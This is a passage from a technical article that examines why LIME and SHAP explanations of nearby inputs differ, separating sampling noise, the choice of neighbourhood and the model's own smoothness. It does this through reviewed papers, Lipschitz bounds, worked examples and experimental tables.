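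To measure stability, they explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times, using the same patches but new random copies each time. They computed Kendall's W for the ten most important patches. It measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The table also gives scores for how realistic the altered pictures were and for how well the explanations located the part of the image that the classifier relied on. Lower is better for both scores.

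| Method | Agreement across runs | Distance from real images | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 30.5 | −1.625 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 6.7 | −1.733 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 56.5 | −1.647 |

LILI's pictures were by far the most realistic and its explanations located the relevant region best, yet its repeated runs agreed with one another slightly less than LIME's did. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because LIME always fills a given patch with the same colour, while a generative model fills it differently depending on which other patches are missing, so the effect of removing one patch varies from copy to copy. Enlarging the hidden areas also makes neighbouring patches overlap. Both effects introduce interactions that a weighted sum of patches can't represent, and when the linear fit is poor, the coefficients depend more on which copies the program draws.

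The experiment explained the same image repeatedly and did not compare similar images, so it measures only run-to-run variation. Its figure for LIME also contrasts with the Jaccard index of about 0.4 in *GLIME*, although both studies describe their settings as LIME's defaults. The two studies used different measures and classifiers, but a difference in how their programs calculated the weights could also explain much of the gap.

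## The view that the model causes it

A user can remove both of the causes discussed so far by evaluating every coalition, which leaves no sampling error, and by using the same background data for every input and no bins. The explanations of two nearby inputs may still differ, because φ is calculated from the model f, and f may behave differently at the two inputs. On the model view, this causes much of the instability, and the remedy is a smoother model.

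### Why an exact explanation has to move

SHAP values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction over the background data. With a fixed background, that average is the same for both neighbours, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\big] = f(x')-f(x)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. If the prediction changes, at least one attribution must change too. In the two-feature lending model, take an applicant who earns 30,000 and whose debt falls from 40.1 to 39.9 per cent of income. The prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.90. With the four past applicants as background, the Shapley values for income and debt go from (−0.30, −0.30) to (−0.10, 0.30). An explainer that gave the same list both times would be wrong at least once.

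*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that SHAP values are locally stable only if the model is. It calls the SHAP values of an input locally stable if, in some region around the input, the attribution of each feature $j$ stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ of its value at the input. The prediction in that region can then differ from its value at the input by at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d$. People who receive an explanation are rarely told how stable the model is, so they can't assume that the SHAP values are stable. A heart disease example compares one patient with the 50 most similar patients in the data. The SHAP value for age is positive for some of them and negative for others, even among patients of nearly the same age.

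They propose publishing more than the SHAP values. An explanation card for a doctor states the region it covers, plots the SHAP values of similar patients, and shows how far changing each feature would move the prediction. It also states in plain language which conclusions the doctor may draw. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with a stated region and small enough tolerances carry information about the model. Their earlier work showed that SHAP values alone carry none if the model can be arbitrarily complex.

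The same sum gives a lower limit on the ratio used in the local Lipschitz estimate. If the changes in $d$ SHAP values add up to $\Delta$, their Euclidean length is at least $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$. So if a twelve-feature model's prediction changes by 1 per unit of input distance, its SHAP values must change by at least about 0.29 per unit.

### A constant prediction and a changing explanation

A stable prediction doesn't guarantee stable SHAP values. Let $f$ be 1 if either of two features exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let the explainer replace absent features with 0. The inputs (0.51, 0.6) and (0.49, 0.6) are 0.02 apart, and the prediction is 1 for both because the second feature exceeds 0.5. To calculate the Shapley values, the explainer needs four outputs per input:

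| Features kept | Query for (0.51, 0.6) | Output | Query for (0.49, 0.6) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | (0.51, 0) | 1 | (0.49, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | (0, 0.6) | 1 | (0, 0.6) | 1 |
| Both | (0.51, 0.6) | 1 | (0.49, 0.6) | 1 |

For the first input, either feature adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). For the second input, the first feature never adds anything and the second always adds 1, so the values are (0, 1). The two explanations are $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.71$ apart, and dividing by the distance between the inputs, 0.02, gives a ratio of about 35. With inputs at 0.501 and 0.499, the ratio would be about 354.

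This difference comes from a single row of the table, where the explainer hides the second feature and the model's output drops from 1 to 0. No random sampling or kernel contributes to it. SHAP depends on the model's output at these masked inputs as well as at the input itself. Someone who checks only that the two predictions agree will wrongly conclude that the model behaved the same way at both inputs, when its output changed on one of the four queries.

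The conclusion doesn't depend on using 0 as the replacement value. If the background is a population spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both features, the Shapley values are (0.125, 0.125) and (−0.125, 0.375). The ratio halves to about 18, and the first feature's Shapley value now changes sign.

The example requires features that interact. Günther and colleagues point out that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature. Changing one feature then changes that feature's attribution by exactly as much as it changes the prediction. In such a model, the explanation can jump without a jump in the prediction only if several features change at once and their effects cancel.

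### Tree models and TreeSHAP

The function in the example is a small decision tree that tests whether the first feature exceeds 0.5 and, if not, whether the second does. Random forests and gradient boosting models combine hundreds of such trees, and their predictions change only in steps, at the thresholds where a tree splits.

For these models, the SHAP package offers TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values from the branches of each tree instead of enumerating coalitions. It makes no random draws, so any difference between the explanations of two neighbours is a difference in φ. One version uses background data. Another handles an absent feature by following both branches of a split and weighting them by the share of training rows that took each. If half of the training rows went each way at both splits of the example tree, this version also gives (0.125, 0.125) and (−0.125, 0.375).

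Exact Shapley values of a tree model are a step function of the input: they are constant between thresholds and can jump at a threshold. When they jump, the ratio behind the local Lipschitz estimate grows without limit as two inputs on either side of the threshold get closer together, as it does at LIME's bin edges.

The size of the jump is more informative. A forest's Shapley values are the average of its trees' values. If only one tree in 500 behaves like the example, with the background at 0, crossing its threshold moves the forest's explanation by 0.71/500, about 0.0014, too little for a user to notice. If all 500 trees split the first feature at the same place, the explanation moves by the full 0.71. Shared thresholds are likely when a feature, such as the number of dependants, takes few distinct values, because the trees have few places to split.

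Steps in the random forests' output may have caused some of the large ratios of explanation change to input change in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's 2018 experiments. KernelSHAP also evaluates the model on masked rows, so steps there could have changed the explanation without changing the prediction for the original input. Measuring exact TreeSHAP on the same forests would have shown how much of the instability was real. Jobson mentions TreeSHAP as a faster way to compute Shapley values and warns that their robustness problems remain unsolved, but the paper's experiment uses only LIME.

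### From a smooth model to stable SHAP values

If a jagged model makes explanations jump, a smooth one should keep them steady. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, set out to prove this. They measure the stability of an explainer by its astuteness, the probability that two nearby inputs get explanations no further apart than a fixed multiple λ of their distance:

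$$A_{r,\lambda} = \mathbb{P}\big[\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p \le \lambda\,\|x-x'\|_p \;\big|\; \|x-x'\|_p \le r\,\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random draws from the data, $r$ is the radius within which points count as nearby, and $p$ sets the type of distance, with $p=2$ giving the usual straight-line distance. Astuteness lies between 0 and 1 and describes the whole dataset, while the local Lipschitz estimate is based on the worst neighbour of a single input.

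Their main result for SHAP is that a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ gives explanations that satisfy the inequality with $\lambda = 2\sqrt[p]{d}\,L$. The proof assumes that absent features are replaced with zeros. Write $x_S$ for the input with the features in $S$ kept and the others set to zero, and $C_S$ for the Shapley weight of coalition $S$. Subtracting the Shapley formulas for $x$ and $x'$ and grouping the terms gives

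$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x') = \sum_{S\not\ni i} C_S\Big\{\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})\big]-\big[f(x_S)-f(x'_S)\big]\Big\}$$

Each square bracket compares the model's outputs for the same coalition at the two inputs. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')| \le \sum_{S\not\ni i} C_S\Big\{\big|f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})\big|+\big|f(x_S)-f(x'_S)\big|\Big\}$$

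Masking can't push the two inputs further apart, because it sets the same features to zero in both. The masked copies are therefore at most $\|x-x'\|_p$ apart, and the Lipschitz condition limits each absolute difference to $L\|x-x'\|_p$. The weights $C_S$ add up to 1, being shares of all the orderings in which the features can join, which leaves

$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')| \le 2L\,\|x-x'\|_p$$

This holds for every feature. If each of $d$ numbers is at most $c$ in absolute value, the $p$-norm of the list is at most $\sqrt[p]{d}\,c$, and so

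$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p \le 2\sqrt[p]{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_p$$

For the lender's twelve features and straight-line distance, the constant is about $6.9L$. If the prediction can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the SHAP values of two applicants 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.035.

### The model has to be smooth on masked inputs too

Few models satisfy a Lipschitz condition everywhere with a small $L$, so Khan and colleagues assume only that two nearby inputs drawn from the data meet the condition with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Their theorem then guarantees an astuteness of at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$. They require the data distribution to cover masked inputs as well as real ones, and say that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when masked inputs are very rare.

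That last step fails for the two-feature example. Suppose the first feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second is 0.6 for everyone. The model predicts 1 for the whole population, so it meets the condition with $\alpha=0$ for any positive $L$, however small. Real inputs never contain a zero, so masked inputs are as rare as possible. The theorem therefore implies an astuteness of 1. But if nearby means within the median distance between two people, 0.29 here, the first feature is on opposite sides of 0.5 in about 17 per cent of nearby pairs. The explanations in those pairs are 0.71 apart, so the astuteness is 0.83 for any λ below about 2.4.

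In the paper's appendix, the lemma behind the theorem defines β as the share of masked inputs whose unmasked originals break the Lipschitz condition, but the proof requires the masked inputs themselves to satisfy it. If masked inputs are rare in the data, α contains almost no information about them.

The inequality is safe if the model is Lipschitz everywhere. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, make that assumption and extend the result to a whole class of methods that work by removing features. Their limit is a product of two factors:

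$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le g\cdot h\cdot\|x-x'\|_2$$

The factor $g$ depends on how the method fills in absent features. It is $L$ for a fixed baseline or for rows of background data, as in KernelSHAP, because the two neighbours receive the same replacement values and an average of $L$-Lipschitz functions is $L$-Lipschitz. The factor $h$ depends on how the method combines the outputs for the different coalitions. It is $2\sqrt d$ for Shapley values and for leave-one-out, which removes a single feature and records the change in output. For SHAP with background data, the product is the same $2\sqrt d\,L$.

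The version of SHAP that conditions on the known features has a larger $g$ because its replacement values change along with the input. If one applicant earns 42,000 and another earns 42,100, it would fill in debts typical of people with each income. Lin and colleagues show that $g$ is then $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute prediction and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features changes. For normally distributed features they give a formula for $M$, which comes to about 1.54 for two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9. A classifier with $L=0.5$ and $B=1$ then has a $g$ of about 3.6 instead of 0.5.

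Lin and colleagues also asked whether a better way of combining the outputs would help. They prove that $h$ is $2\sqrt d$ for any method that adds up the coalition outputs with fixed weights and always gives a feature a value between its smallest and largest contribution to any coalition. They infer that, for meaningful attributions, the stability of the explanation in some sense reduces to the stability of the model. This is the purest form of the view that the model causes the instability, but it rests on comparing upper limits, and actual jumps can differ between methods. In the two-feature example, the leave-one-out values change by 1 between the two inputs, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), while the Shapley values change by 0.71.

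Decision trees and random forests have no finite Lipschitz constant, so none of these limits applies to them.

### How far the limits are from what happens

Where the theorems do apply, their limits are higher than necessary. With a single feature, the SHAP value is $f(x)-f(0)$, which changes at a rate of at most $L$, half the limit of $2L$. With two features and a baseline of zero, working through the four coalitions gives a worst case of $\sqrt{1.5}\,L\approx1.22L$, against a limit of $2.83L$. The limits are too high because the proof allows the two square brackets to take their largest possible values with opposite signs for every coalition and every feature at once, which can't happen in a real model.

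The gap grows with the number of features. If a linear model gives each of twelve features a weight of 1, each SHAP value changes by the same amount as its feature, so the true constant is 1. The model's Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{12}$, so the upper limit is $2\sqrt{12}\times\sqrt{12}=24$. The true constant also equals the lower limit of $L/\sqrt d$ from the adding-up argument. For a model with twelve features, then, knowing $L$ narrows the SHAP constant only to a range whose upper end is 24 times its lower end.

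Khan and colleagues compared predicted and observed astuteness on trained models. For each model, they calculated the share of nearby pairs of points whose predictions met the Lipschitz condition at several values of $L$, and used it to predict the minimum astuteness at each λ. The table gives the areas under the observed and predicted curves for SHAP, scaled from 0 to 1, with the prediction in brackets. Three of the datasets are artificial, and Telescope contains simulated readings from a gamma-ray telescope.

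| Dataset | Two-layer network | Four-layer network | Linear classifier | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Skin | 0.954 (0.369) | 0.969 (0.480) | 0.994 (0.950) | 0.945 (0.184) |
| Nonlinear Additive | 0.978 (0.618) | 0.981 (0.696) | 0.972 (0.520) | 0.971 (0.229) |
| Switch | 0.998 (0.945) | 0.996 (0.909) | 0.994 (0.950) | 0.969 (0.412) |
| Telescope | 0.962 (0.637) | 0.955 (0.610) | 0.980 (0.756) | 0.969 (0.467) |

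The observed value was always above the predicted minimum, but the margin for SHAP ranged from 0.04 to 0.76 across all datasets. The predicted minimums varied far more than the observed values, which hardly changed. On the first two datasets, the models with higher predicted minimums also had more stable explanations. On Telescope, the support vector machine had the lowest predicted minimum but the second most stable explanations.

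Their radius for nearby points was the median distance between pairs of points, so half of all pairs counted as neighbours. In Orange Skin, which has ten independent features with a standard deviation of 1, that radius is about 4.3, compared with 0.1 in the 2018 experiments. Little can be learned from results at such distances about neighbours that a user would call nearly identical. A worst-case result that relies on a single global constant is often far too cautious, as Lin and colleagues concede about their own limits.

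Sengupta and colleagues derived an upper limit of another kind, for explanations under small random noise. If the model's output changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of input, and the explanation by at most $L_E$ per unit of output, then noise of size ε on the input changes the explanation by at most

$$L_E\,L_f\,\varepsilon$$

A one-dimensional linear case reaches this limit. If $f(x)=ax$ and the explanation is $b$ times the output, with $a$ and $b$ positive, shifting $x$ by $\varepsilon$ changes the explanation by exactly $ab\,\varepsilon$.

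However, the theorem assumes that the explanation depends only on the model's output, so two inputs with the same prediction must have the same explanation. This assumption fails for SHAP, since the inputs (0.51, 0.6) and (0.49, 0.6) both have a prediction of 1 but different Shapley values, which no finite $L_E$ allows. It also fails for LIME, which fits its coefficients to thousands of outputs. The linear case is therefore not evidence that LIME or SHAP come close to their worst case.

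### Making the model smoother

Experiments can test this view more directly by changing the model's smoothness while keeping the explainer fixed. Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network three times on the same data, with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on its Lipschitz constant. They enforced the limit by shrinking a layer's weights whenever an update made them too large. For SHAP and two other removal-based methods, explanations of the constrained networks reached an astuteness of 1 at a lower λ than those of the unconstrained network, and the stronger limit lowered that λ further.

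Strong smoothing reduced test accuracy. On the MNIST digits, accuracy was 97.6 per cent without a constraint, 96.9 with the weak one and 80.9 with the strong one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 49.7, 49.1 and 32.8 per cent. The weak constraint gave some gain in stability with little loss of accuracy.

Part of the gain may come from scale, though. Halving every output of a model also halves its Lipschitz constant, its SHAP values and the differences between them. Astuteness at a given λ then goes up, although the ranking of the features and the relative sizes of their SHAP values stay the same. A constrained network may well produce less extreme outputs, and Khan and colleagues didn't rescale the attributions to check for this.

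Lin and colleagues smoothed their networks with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' stretch factors, where a layer's stretch factor is the most it can stretch its input. Weight decay lowers an upper limit on each factor. In tests on wine-quality data and MNIST, the Shapley values changed less under noise as the penalty increased. For the wine data, this was true for all three ways of filling in absent features. The objection about scale also applies here if the penalty made the predictions less extreme.

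Jobson's test of LIME is much smaller. The model was a random forest with default settings, trained on the Boston housing data. Jobson smoothed it by averaging its predictions over 100 copies of each row, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every feature. LIME explained each prediction with three features. For each row, Jobson compared the explanation with that of every other row, divided the difference by the distance between the two rows, and took the largest ratio. The stability score is the average of these largest ratios over the rows, so a lower score is better.

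The score was 2.78 for the original forest and 2.60 for the smoothed one. Jobson calls this a substantial improvement, but it is a fall of only 6 per cent. The paper uses one dataset, has no error bars, and doesn't report how much the score changes when LIME runs twice on the same forest. Noise between runs could produce a gap of that size. Jobson also doesn't say how the features were scaled. In the original units of the Boston data, noise of 0.1 is trivial for the property tax rate, which is in the hundreds, and large for the nitric oxide concentration, which is below 1. The forest's steps may therefore cause very little of the instability, or they may cause most of it and the smoothing was too weak to remove them.

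Applying the model view requires knowing how smooth a network is, but its exact Lipschitz constant is intractable to compute in general. In *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024) propose the stable rank as a substitute that is easier to compute. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is a softer version of the ordinary rank, which counts how many independent directions the matrix preserves. Earlier experiments had found that networks with a high stable rank also tend to have a high Lipschitz constant. Simpson and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that depends on the stable rank, and recommend the stable rank as a rule of thumb for how robust a network's explanations will be.

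The stable rank is a flawed general guide because it ignores the scale of the weights. Multiplying a weight matrix by ten leaves its stable rank unchanged but makes that layer respond ten times as strongly. The stable rank can therefore help to compare networks with weights of similar size, but it can't replace measuring the Lipschitz constant. The theory, which includes an astuteness guarantee for LIME, also assumes that the model has derivatives of every order. Tree models don't meet this assumption, and neither do networks with the common ReLU activation, whose outputs have kinks.

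### The same models explained by LIME and by SHAP

If the model alone determined how stable explanations are, LIME and SHAP should be about equally stable on the same model. Khan and colleagues tested both on OpenXAI, a benchmark that supplies datasets with pretrained models. They averaged astuteness over values of λ from 0.1 to 1.1 and compared it with the benchmark's own measure, relative input stability, for which lower is better.

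| Model | Dataset | Astuteness, SHAP | Astuteness, LIME | Relative instability, SHAP | Relative instability, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Synthetic | 0.198 | 0.379 | 5.96 | 5.53 |
| Neural network | HELOC | 0.130 | 0.506 | 1.57 | 1.19 |
| Neural network | COMPAS | 0.276 | 0.515 | 4.24 | 4.49 |
| Neural network | Adult | 0.085 | 0.206 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Logistic regression | Synthetic | 0.209 | 0.029 | 5.67 | 9.35 |
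| Logistic regression | HELOC | 0.177 | 0.045 | 1.46 | 4.53 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS | 0.160 | 0.352 | 3.12 | 4.24 |
| Logistic regression | Adult | 0.114 | 0.042 | 1.86 | 1.72 |

LIME had the higher astuteness on all four neural networks, and SHAP on three of the four logistic regressions. The same method ranked higher on both measures in five of the eight rows. The split by model type also fits two earlier results that seemed to conflict. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found SHAP more stable when explaining logistic regressions, while Vascotto and colleagues found LIME more stable when explaining neural networks, including networks trained on HELOC and Adult.

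The model clearly affects stability, but so does the explainer. On the HELOC network, LIME's astuteness was nearly four times that of SHAP. A simpler model also didn't always give more stable explanations. LIME's astuteness was lower with logistic regression than with the neural network on every dataset. A logistic regression with large weights can be steeper than a neural network, but Khan and colleagues don't report the models' Lipschitz constants, so we can't tell from the table whether the smoother model had the more stable explanations in each case. The more stable explainer wasn't always the more faithful one either. LIME had higher astuteness on the synthetic data and COMPAS, but changing the features that SHAP ranked as important moved the neural network's prediction further than changing those that LIME ranked as important.

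LIME with its default bins can be unstable however smooth the model is. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that tabular LIME would not be astute under their definition, whatever the model's Lipschitz constant, because of the jumps at bin edges.

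## Separating the three causes by experiment

When two nearly identical applicants get clearly different explanations, a user can run four experiments on the pair to find out why. The first reruns the explainer to measure the sampling noise. The second evaluates every coalition, if the number of features allows it, to get the target explanations without noise. The third changes the kernel, bins or background data while keeping the model fixed, and the fourth smooths the model while keeping those settings fixed. Only the noise's contribution can be given as a definite percentage of the difference.

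### Subtracting the sampling noise

The first experiment uses the fact that, with independent random draws, the expected squared difference between two explanations is the squared difference between their targets plus the sampling variance at each input. The numbers in this example are invented. A user explains each of two applicants 20 times, with a new seed every time, and compares every run for one applicant with every run for the other. The 400 squared distances average 0.010. For each applicant, the user then calculates the variance of each attribution across the 20 runs and adds these variances up, which gives 0.003 for both. That leaves

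$$0.010 - 0.003 - 0.003 = 0.004$$

Sampling noise therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the mean squared difference. Explanations from a single pair of runs are typically about 0.10 apart, while the targets are only $\sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.063$ apart. Two runs for the same applicant differ by about $\sqrt{0.006} \approx 0.077$, the noise floor.

The remainder is an estimate whose accuracy depends on the number of runs. If the noise is normal and spread evenly over ten features, the 0.004 has a standard error of about 0.0007 with 20 runs per applicant and 0.0015 with five. When the two targets are identical, the subtraction gives a slightly negative number about half the time. Replacing these negative values with zero would make an average over many pairs too high.

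Repeating the measurement with four times as many samples provides a check. This should cut the variance at each input to a quarter, so the mean squared difference in the example should fall to $0.004 + 0.006/4 = 0.0055$. If it doesn't, something other than ordinary sampling error is changing with the sample size. Feature selection is a likely cause. If two features tie for the last place among the selected features, each may get a coefficient of 0.7 in half the runs and zero in the rest, so both average 0.35, which is not the target of either. Turning selection off in both packages before measuring anything avoids this problem.

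Sharing the random draws removes much of the noise without extra computation. If the program uses the same coalitions or the same synthetic rows for both applicants, the two sampling errors tend to point the same way and partly cancel when the explanations are compared. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the noise in the example falls from 0.006 to 0.0006. Both explanations still contain the common error, so sharing the draws improves the comparison but not the explanations. In the LIME package, it means creating a new explainer with the same seed before each call.

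### Noise in a ranking

The subtraction works for squared distances. It doesn't work for rankings, where a tiny error can swap two features or have no effect at all, depending on how close they are. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask instead whether repeated runs separate the features of one explanation. They run the explainer 50 times on an input, estimate the distribution $p$ of each feature's attribution, and measure how little the distributions of two features overlap:

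$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart, a threshold set by Conti and colleagues. For two normal distributions with the same spread, their formula implies that the averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to reach this threshold. If a lender's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the lender can confidently rank income above debt only when their average attributions differ by at least 0.027.

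Conti and colleagues applied the measure to 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. With a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as large as LIME's on every input in two datasets, on 96 per cent of inputs in the third and on 74 per cent in the fourth. In the first two, SHAP's attributions hardly varied between runs, which they put down to the large number of samples.

A user could extend the test to two neighbouring inputs by applying it to each. If income ranks clearly above debt for one applicant and clearly below it for the other, noise is very unlikely to have caused the reversal. If the distributions overlap for either applicant, noise may have caused it. The test cannot show whether a real reversal comes from a bin edge or from a jump in the model, because Conti and colleagues hold the model, the input and the explainer's settings fixed while they measure the overlap.

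### Computing the target exactly

To remove sampling error with the lender's twelve features, the user has to raise KernelSHAP's budget to all 4,096 coalitions. If both applicants are explained with the same background data, a single run for each then shows the whole difference between the targets. For tree models, TreeSHAP also avoids sampling error, with any number of features. In the invented example, an exact calculation should give a squared difference close to 0.004. The user should redraw a random background for every run if it stands in for all past applicants, and keep it fixed if the lender chose it as the comparison group.

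LIME's package has no exact option, but using 80,000 rows instead of 5,000 would reduce the noise in the example from 0.006 to about 0.0004, a tenth of the remainder. This is usually practical for one pair of applicants, but not for a whole test set.

### Changing the neighbourhood and then the model

Any remaining difference comes from the targets, which depend on both the neighbourhood and the model. Three pairs of neighbours from the earlier examples show what the last two experiments can reveal. The first pair are aged 39.9 and 40.1, and the prediction rises linearly with age. The other two pairs have debts of 40.1 and 39.9 per cent of income, and the lending model's prediction for low earners jumps at 40 per cent.

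Smoothing the lending model replaces each prediction with its average over debts up to 10 percentage points higher or lower. The prediction for low earners then falls steadily from 0.90 at a debt of 30 per cent to 0.10 at 50 per cent. The calculation assumes the past applicants in the background have debts outside that range. All distances in the table are between target explanations.

| Pair of neighbours | Original | Different neighbourhood, same model | Smoothed model, same neighbourhood |
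|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ages 39.9 and 40.1 | 0.133 | 0 (no bins) | 0.133 |
| SHAP, both earn 30,000 | 0.63 | at least 0.57 (any shared background) | 0.006 |
| SHAP, both earn 42,000 | 0.28 | 0 (only high earners as background) | 0.003 |

In the first row, the bins cause the difference. Switching them off removes it, while smoothing has no effect because a straight line is already smooth. In the second row, the difference comes from the model. The prediction changes by 0.80 between the two applicants and the changes in SHAP's attributions must add up to that amount, so no choice of background can bring the explanations closer than $0.80/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$. In the third row, either remedy removes nearly all of the difference.

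The user has to measure the noise again after every change, because the settings affect it too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a narrower LIME kernel raises the mean squared difference from 0.010 to 0.022 and the variance at each input from 0.003 to 0.010. The squared difference between the targets has then halved, from 0.004 to 0.002, but a user who compared only the mean squared differences would conclude that the narrower kernel had moved the targets further apart.

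Averaging the predictions over noisy copies of each row smooths them without changing the trained model, whereas Lipschitz-constrained training produces a different model that may also be less accurate. The noisy copies should use the same offsets in every query, because otherwise the smoothed model becomes random and adds to the variance. Dividing each list of attributions by the sum of its absolute values guards against a smoother model appearing more stable only because its outputs are less extreme.

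### Why the remainder has no unique split

The 60 per cent in the first example has a clear meaning because noise is measured against a natural zero, the explanation computed with unlimited samples. The figure depends on the sampling budget, so anyone who reports it should also report the budget. For a fixed budget, model and settings, it has only one value.

Neither the neighbourhood nor the model has such a zero. Every explainer needs some neighbourhood, so its effect can only be measured against another one, and the result depends on which one is chosen. For the two applicants who earn 42,000, a background of high earners reduces the distance from 0.28 to 0, but a background of a single person with a low income and high debt doubles it to 0.57. The first comparison would suggest that the original neighbourhood caused all of the instability, and the second that it was reducing it.

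The order of the experiments matters as well. For that pair, a user who changes the background first attributes all of the instability to the neighbourhood, while one who smooths the model first attributes 99 per cent of it to the model. Both measurements are correct, because the explanations move when the model jumps for low earners and the background also contains low earners, and removing either condition is enough to steady them. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley's rule does, would give each cause about half, but that split is a convention for sharing credit rather than a measured result.

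The limit on how fast C-LIME's explanations can change has the same form, with the model's steepest gradient divided by the sampling width. Halving the gradient therefore lowers the limit as much as doubling the width does.

A user can still report the remainder usefully by giving the target difference for each combination of settings and model. With two neighbourhoods and two versions of the model, this gives four numbers, from which a reader can see which remedies work alone and which work only together. The result doesn't have to be expressed in percentages.

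### A changed input measured against a noise floor

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* comes closest to the first experiment on real data, although it changes the input more than slightly. Its author trained a random forest of 200 trees on the Adult census data and then froze it. A processing step before the forest replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins that had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. With three bins, this moved ages by 6.4 years on average. KernelSHAP and LIME explained the same 120 people with the original and binned ages. KernelSHAP used 1,500 of the 4,096 coalitions and 40 background rows, and LIME used 5,000 rows without its own binning.

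To measure its noise floor, each explainer was rerun on the unchanged data with different seeds, three times for KernelSHAP and five times for LIME. The median change in age's attribution was 0.0003 for KernelSHAP and 0.0022 for LIME. These values are in different units, but as a share of all attributions, LIME's noise was still about five times KernelSHAP's.

The next table gives the median change in the attribution of age as a multiple of the explainer's noise floor. The two versions of each person shared their random draws, which cancelled much of the noise, so the change is roughly the change in the value the explainer estimates. The last two columns use this to estimate the share of the squared difference that would be noise if someone ran each explainer once on each version with independent seeds. For a ratio $r$, that share is $1/(1+r^2)$. The shares are rough because the published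 ratios are medians over people.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP, change ÷ floor | LIME, change ÷ floor | KernelSHAP, noise share | LIME, noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | under 0.1% | 9% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1% | 74% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 8% | over 99% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 1% | 51% |
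| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 15% | 99% |

KernelSHAP's attribution of age moved by more than its noise floor in all six conditions. LIME's did so only with three bins, and only barely when those were equal-frequency bins. So for the same model, people and change to the data, KernelSHAP's changes were mostly real, while LIME's were often mostly noise for a user relying on single runs.

Binning age hardly changed the rankings. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for KernelSHAP and 0.986 for LIME, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100% in every condition. Two LIME runs on unchanged data had a correlation of only 0.944. This comparison favours the binned data because the two reruns used different random draws, but it shows that binning age changed LIME's ranking less than a new seed did.

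The predicted class also rarely changed, flipping for 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people. For 45 to 94 per cent, the class stayed the same but KernelSHAP's attribution for age moved beyond the 95th percentile of its noise. A prediction can move without changing the predicted class, and the size of that movement had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the size of the change in KernelSHAP's attribution. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.1.

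The paper leaves open three possible causes of the gap between the explainers. First, SHAP's attributions must absorb any change in the prediction, while LIME's intercept can absorb it instead. Second, LIME fits a straight line across several bins, which may average out the steps. Third, LIME's noise may hide an effect of similar size. The third is the weakest, because independent noise makes differences larger on average, and with shared draws LIME's changes were often far below its noise floor. The paper proposes testing the second by narrowing LIME's kernel. If LIME averages over the steps, its attributions should start to change once the neighbourhood is narrower than a bin.

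The experiment also contains a proof that the boundary between the input and the model is partly a matter of description. KernelSHAP builds each masked row by taking some features from the person and the rest from a background row. Binning the age before or after this mixing gives the same row. So if $q$ is the binning step and $B$ the background data,

$$\phi(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \phi(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

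The left side of the identity uses a changed model with an unchanged input, and the right side uses the original model with a changed input and background. A numerical check on 12 people showed no difference between the two sides. LIME has no such identity because it draws its rows and fits its line on the original scale.

The argument extends to smoothing. If a smoothed model averages the original model's predictions over a fixed set of offsets $\delta$, its Shapley values are the original model's values for input $x+\delta$ and background $B+\delta$, averaged over the same offsets. For KernelSHAP, smoothing the model is therefore the same calculation as averaging over shifted neighbourhoods, which is another reason the remainder doesn't divide into separate shares for the model and the neighbourhood.

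### Retraining compared with redrawing the background

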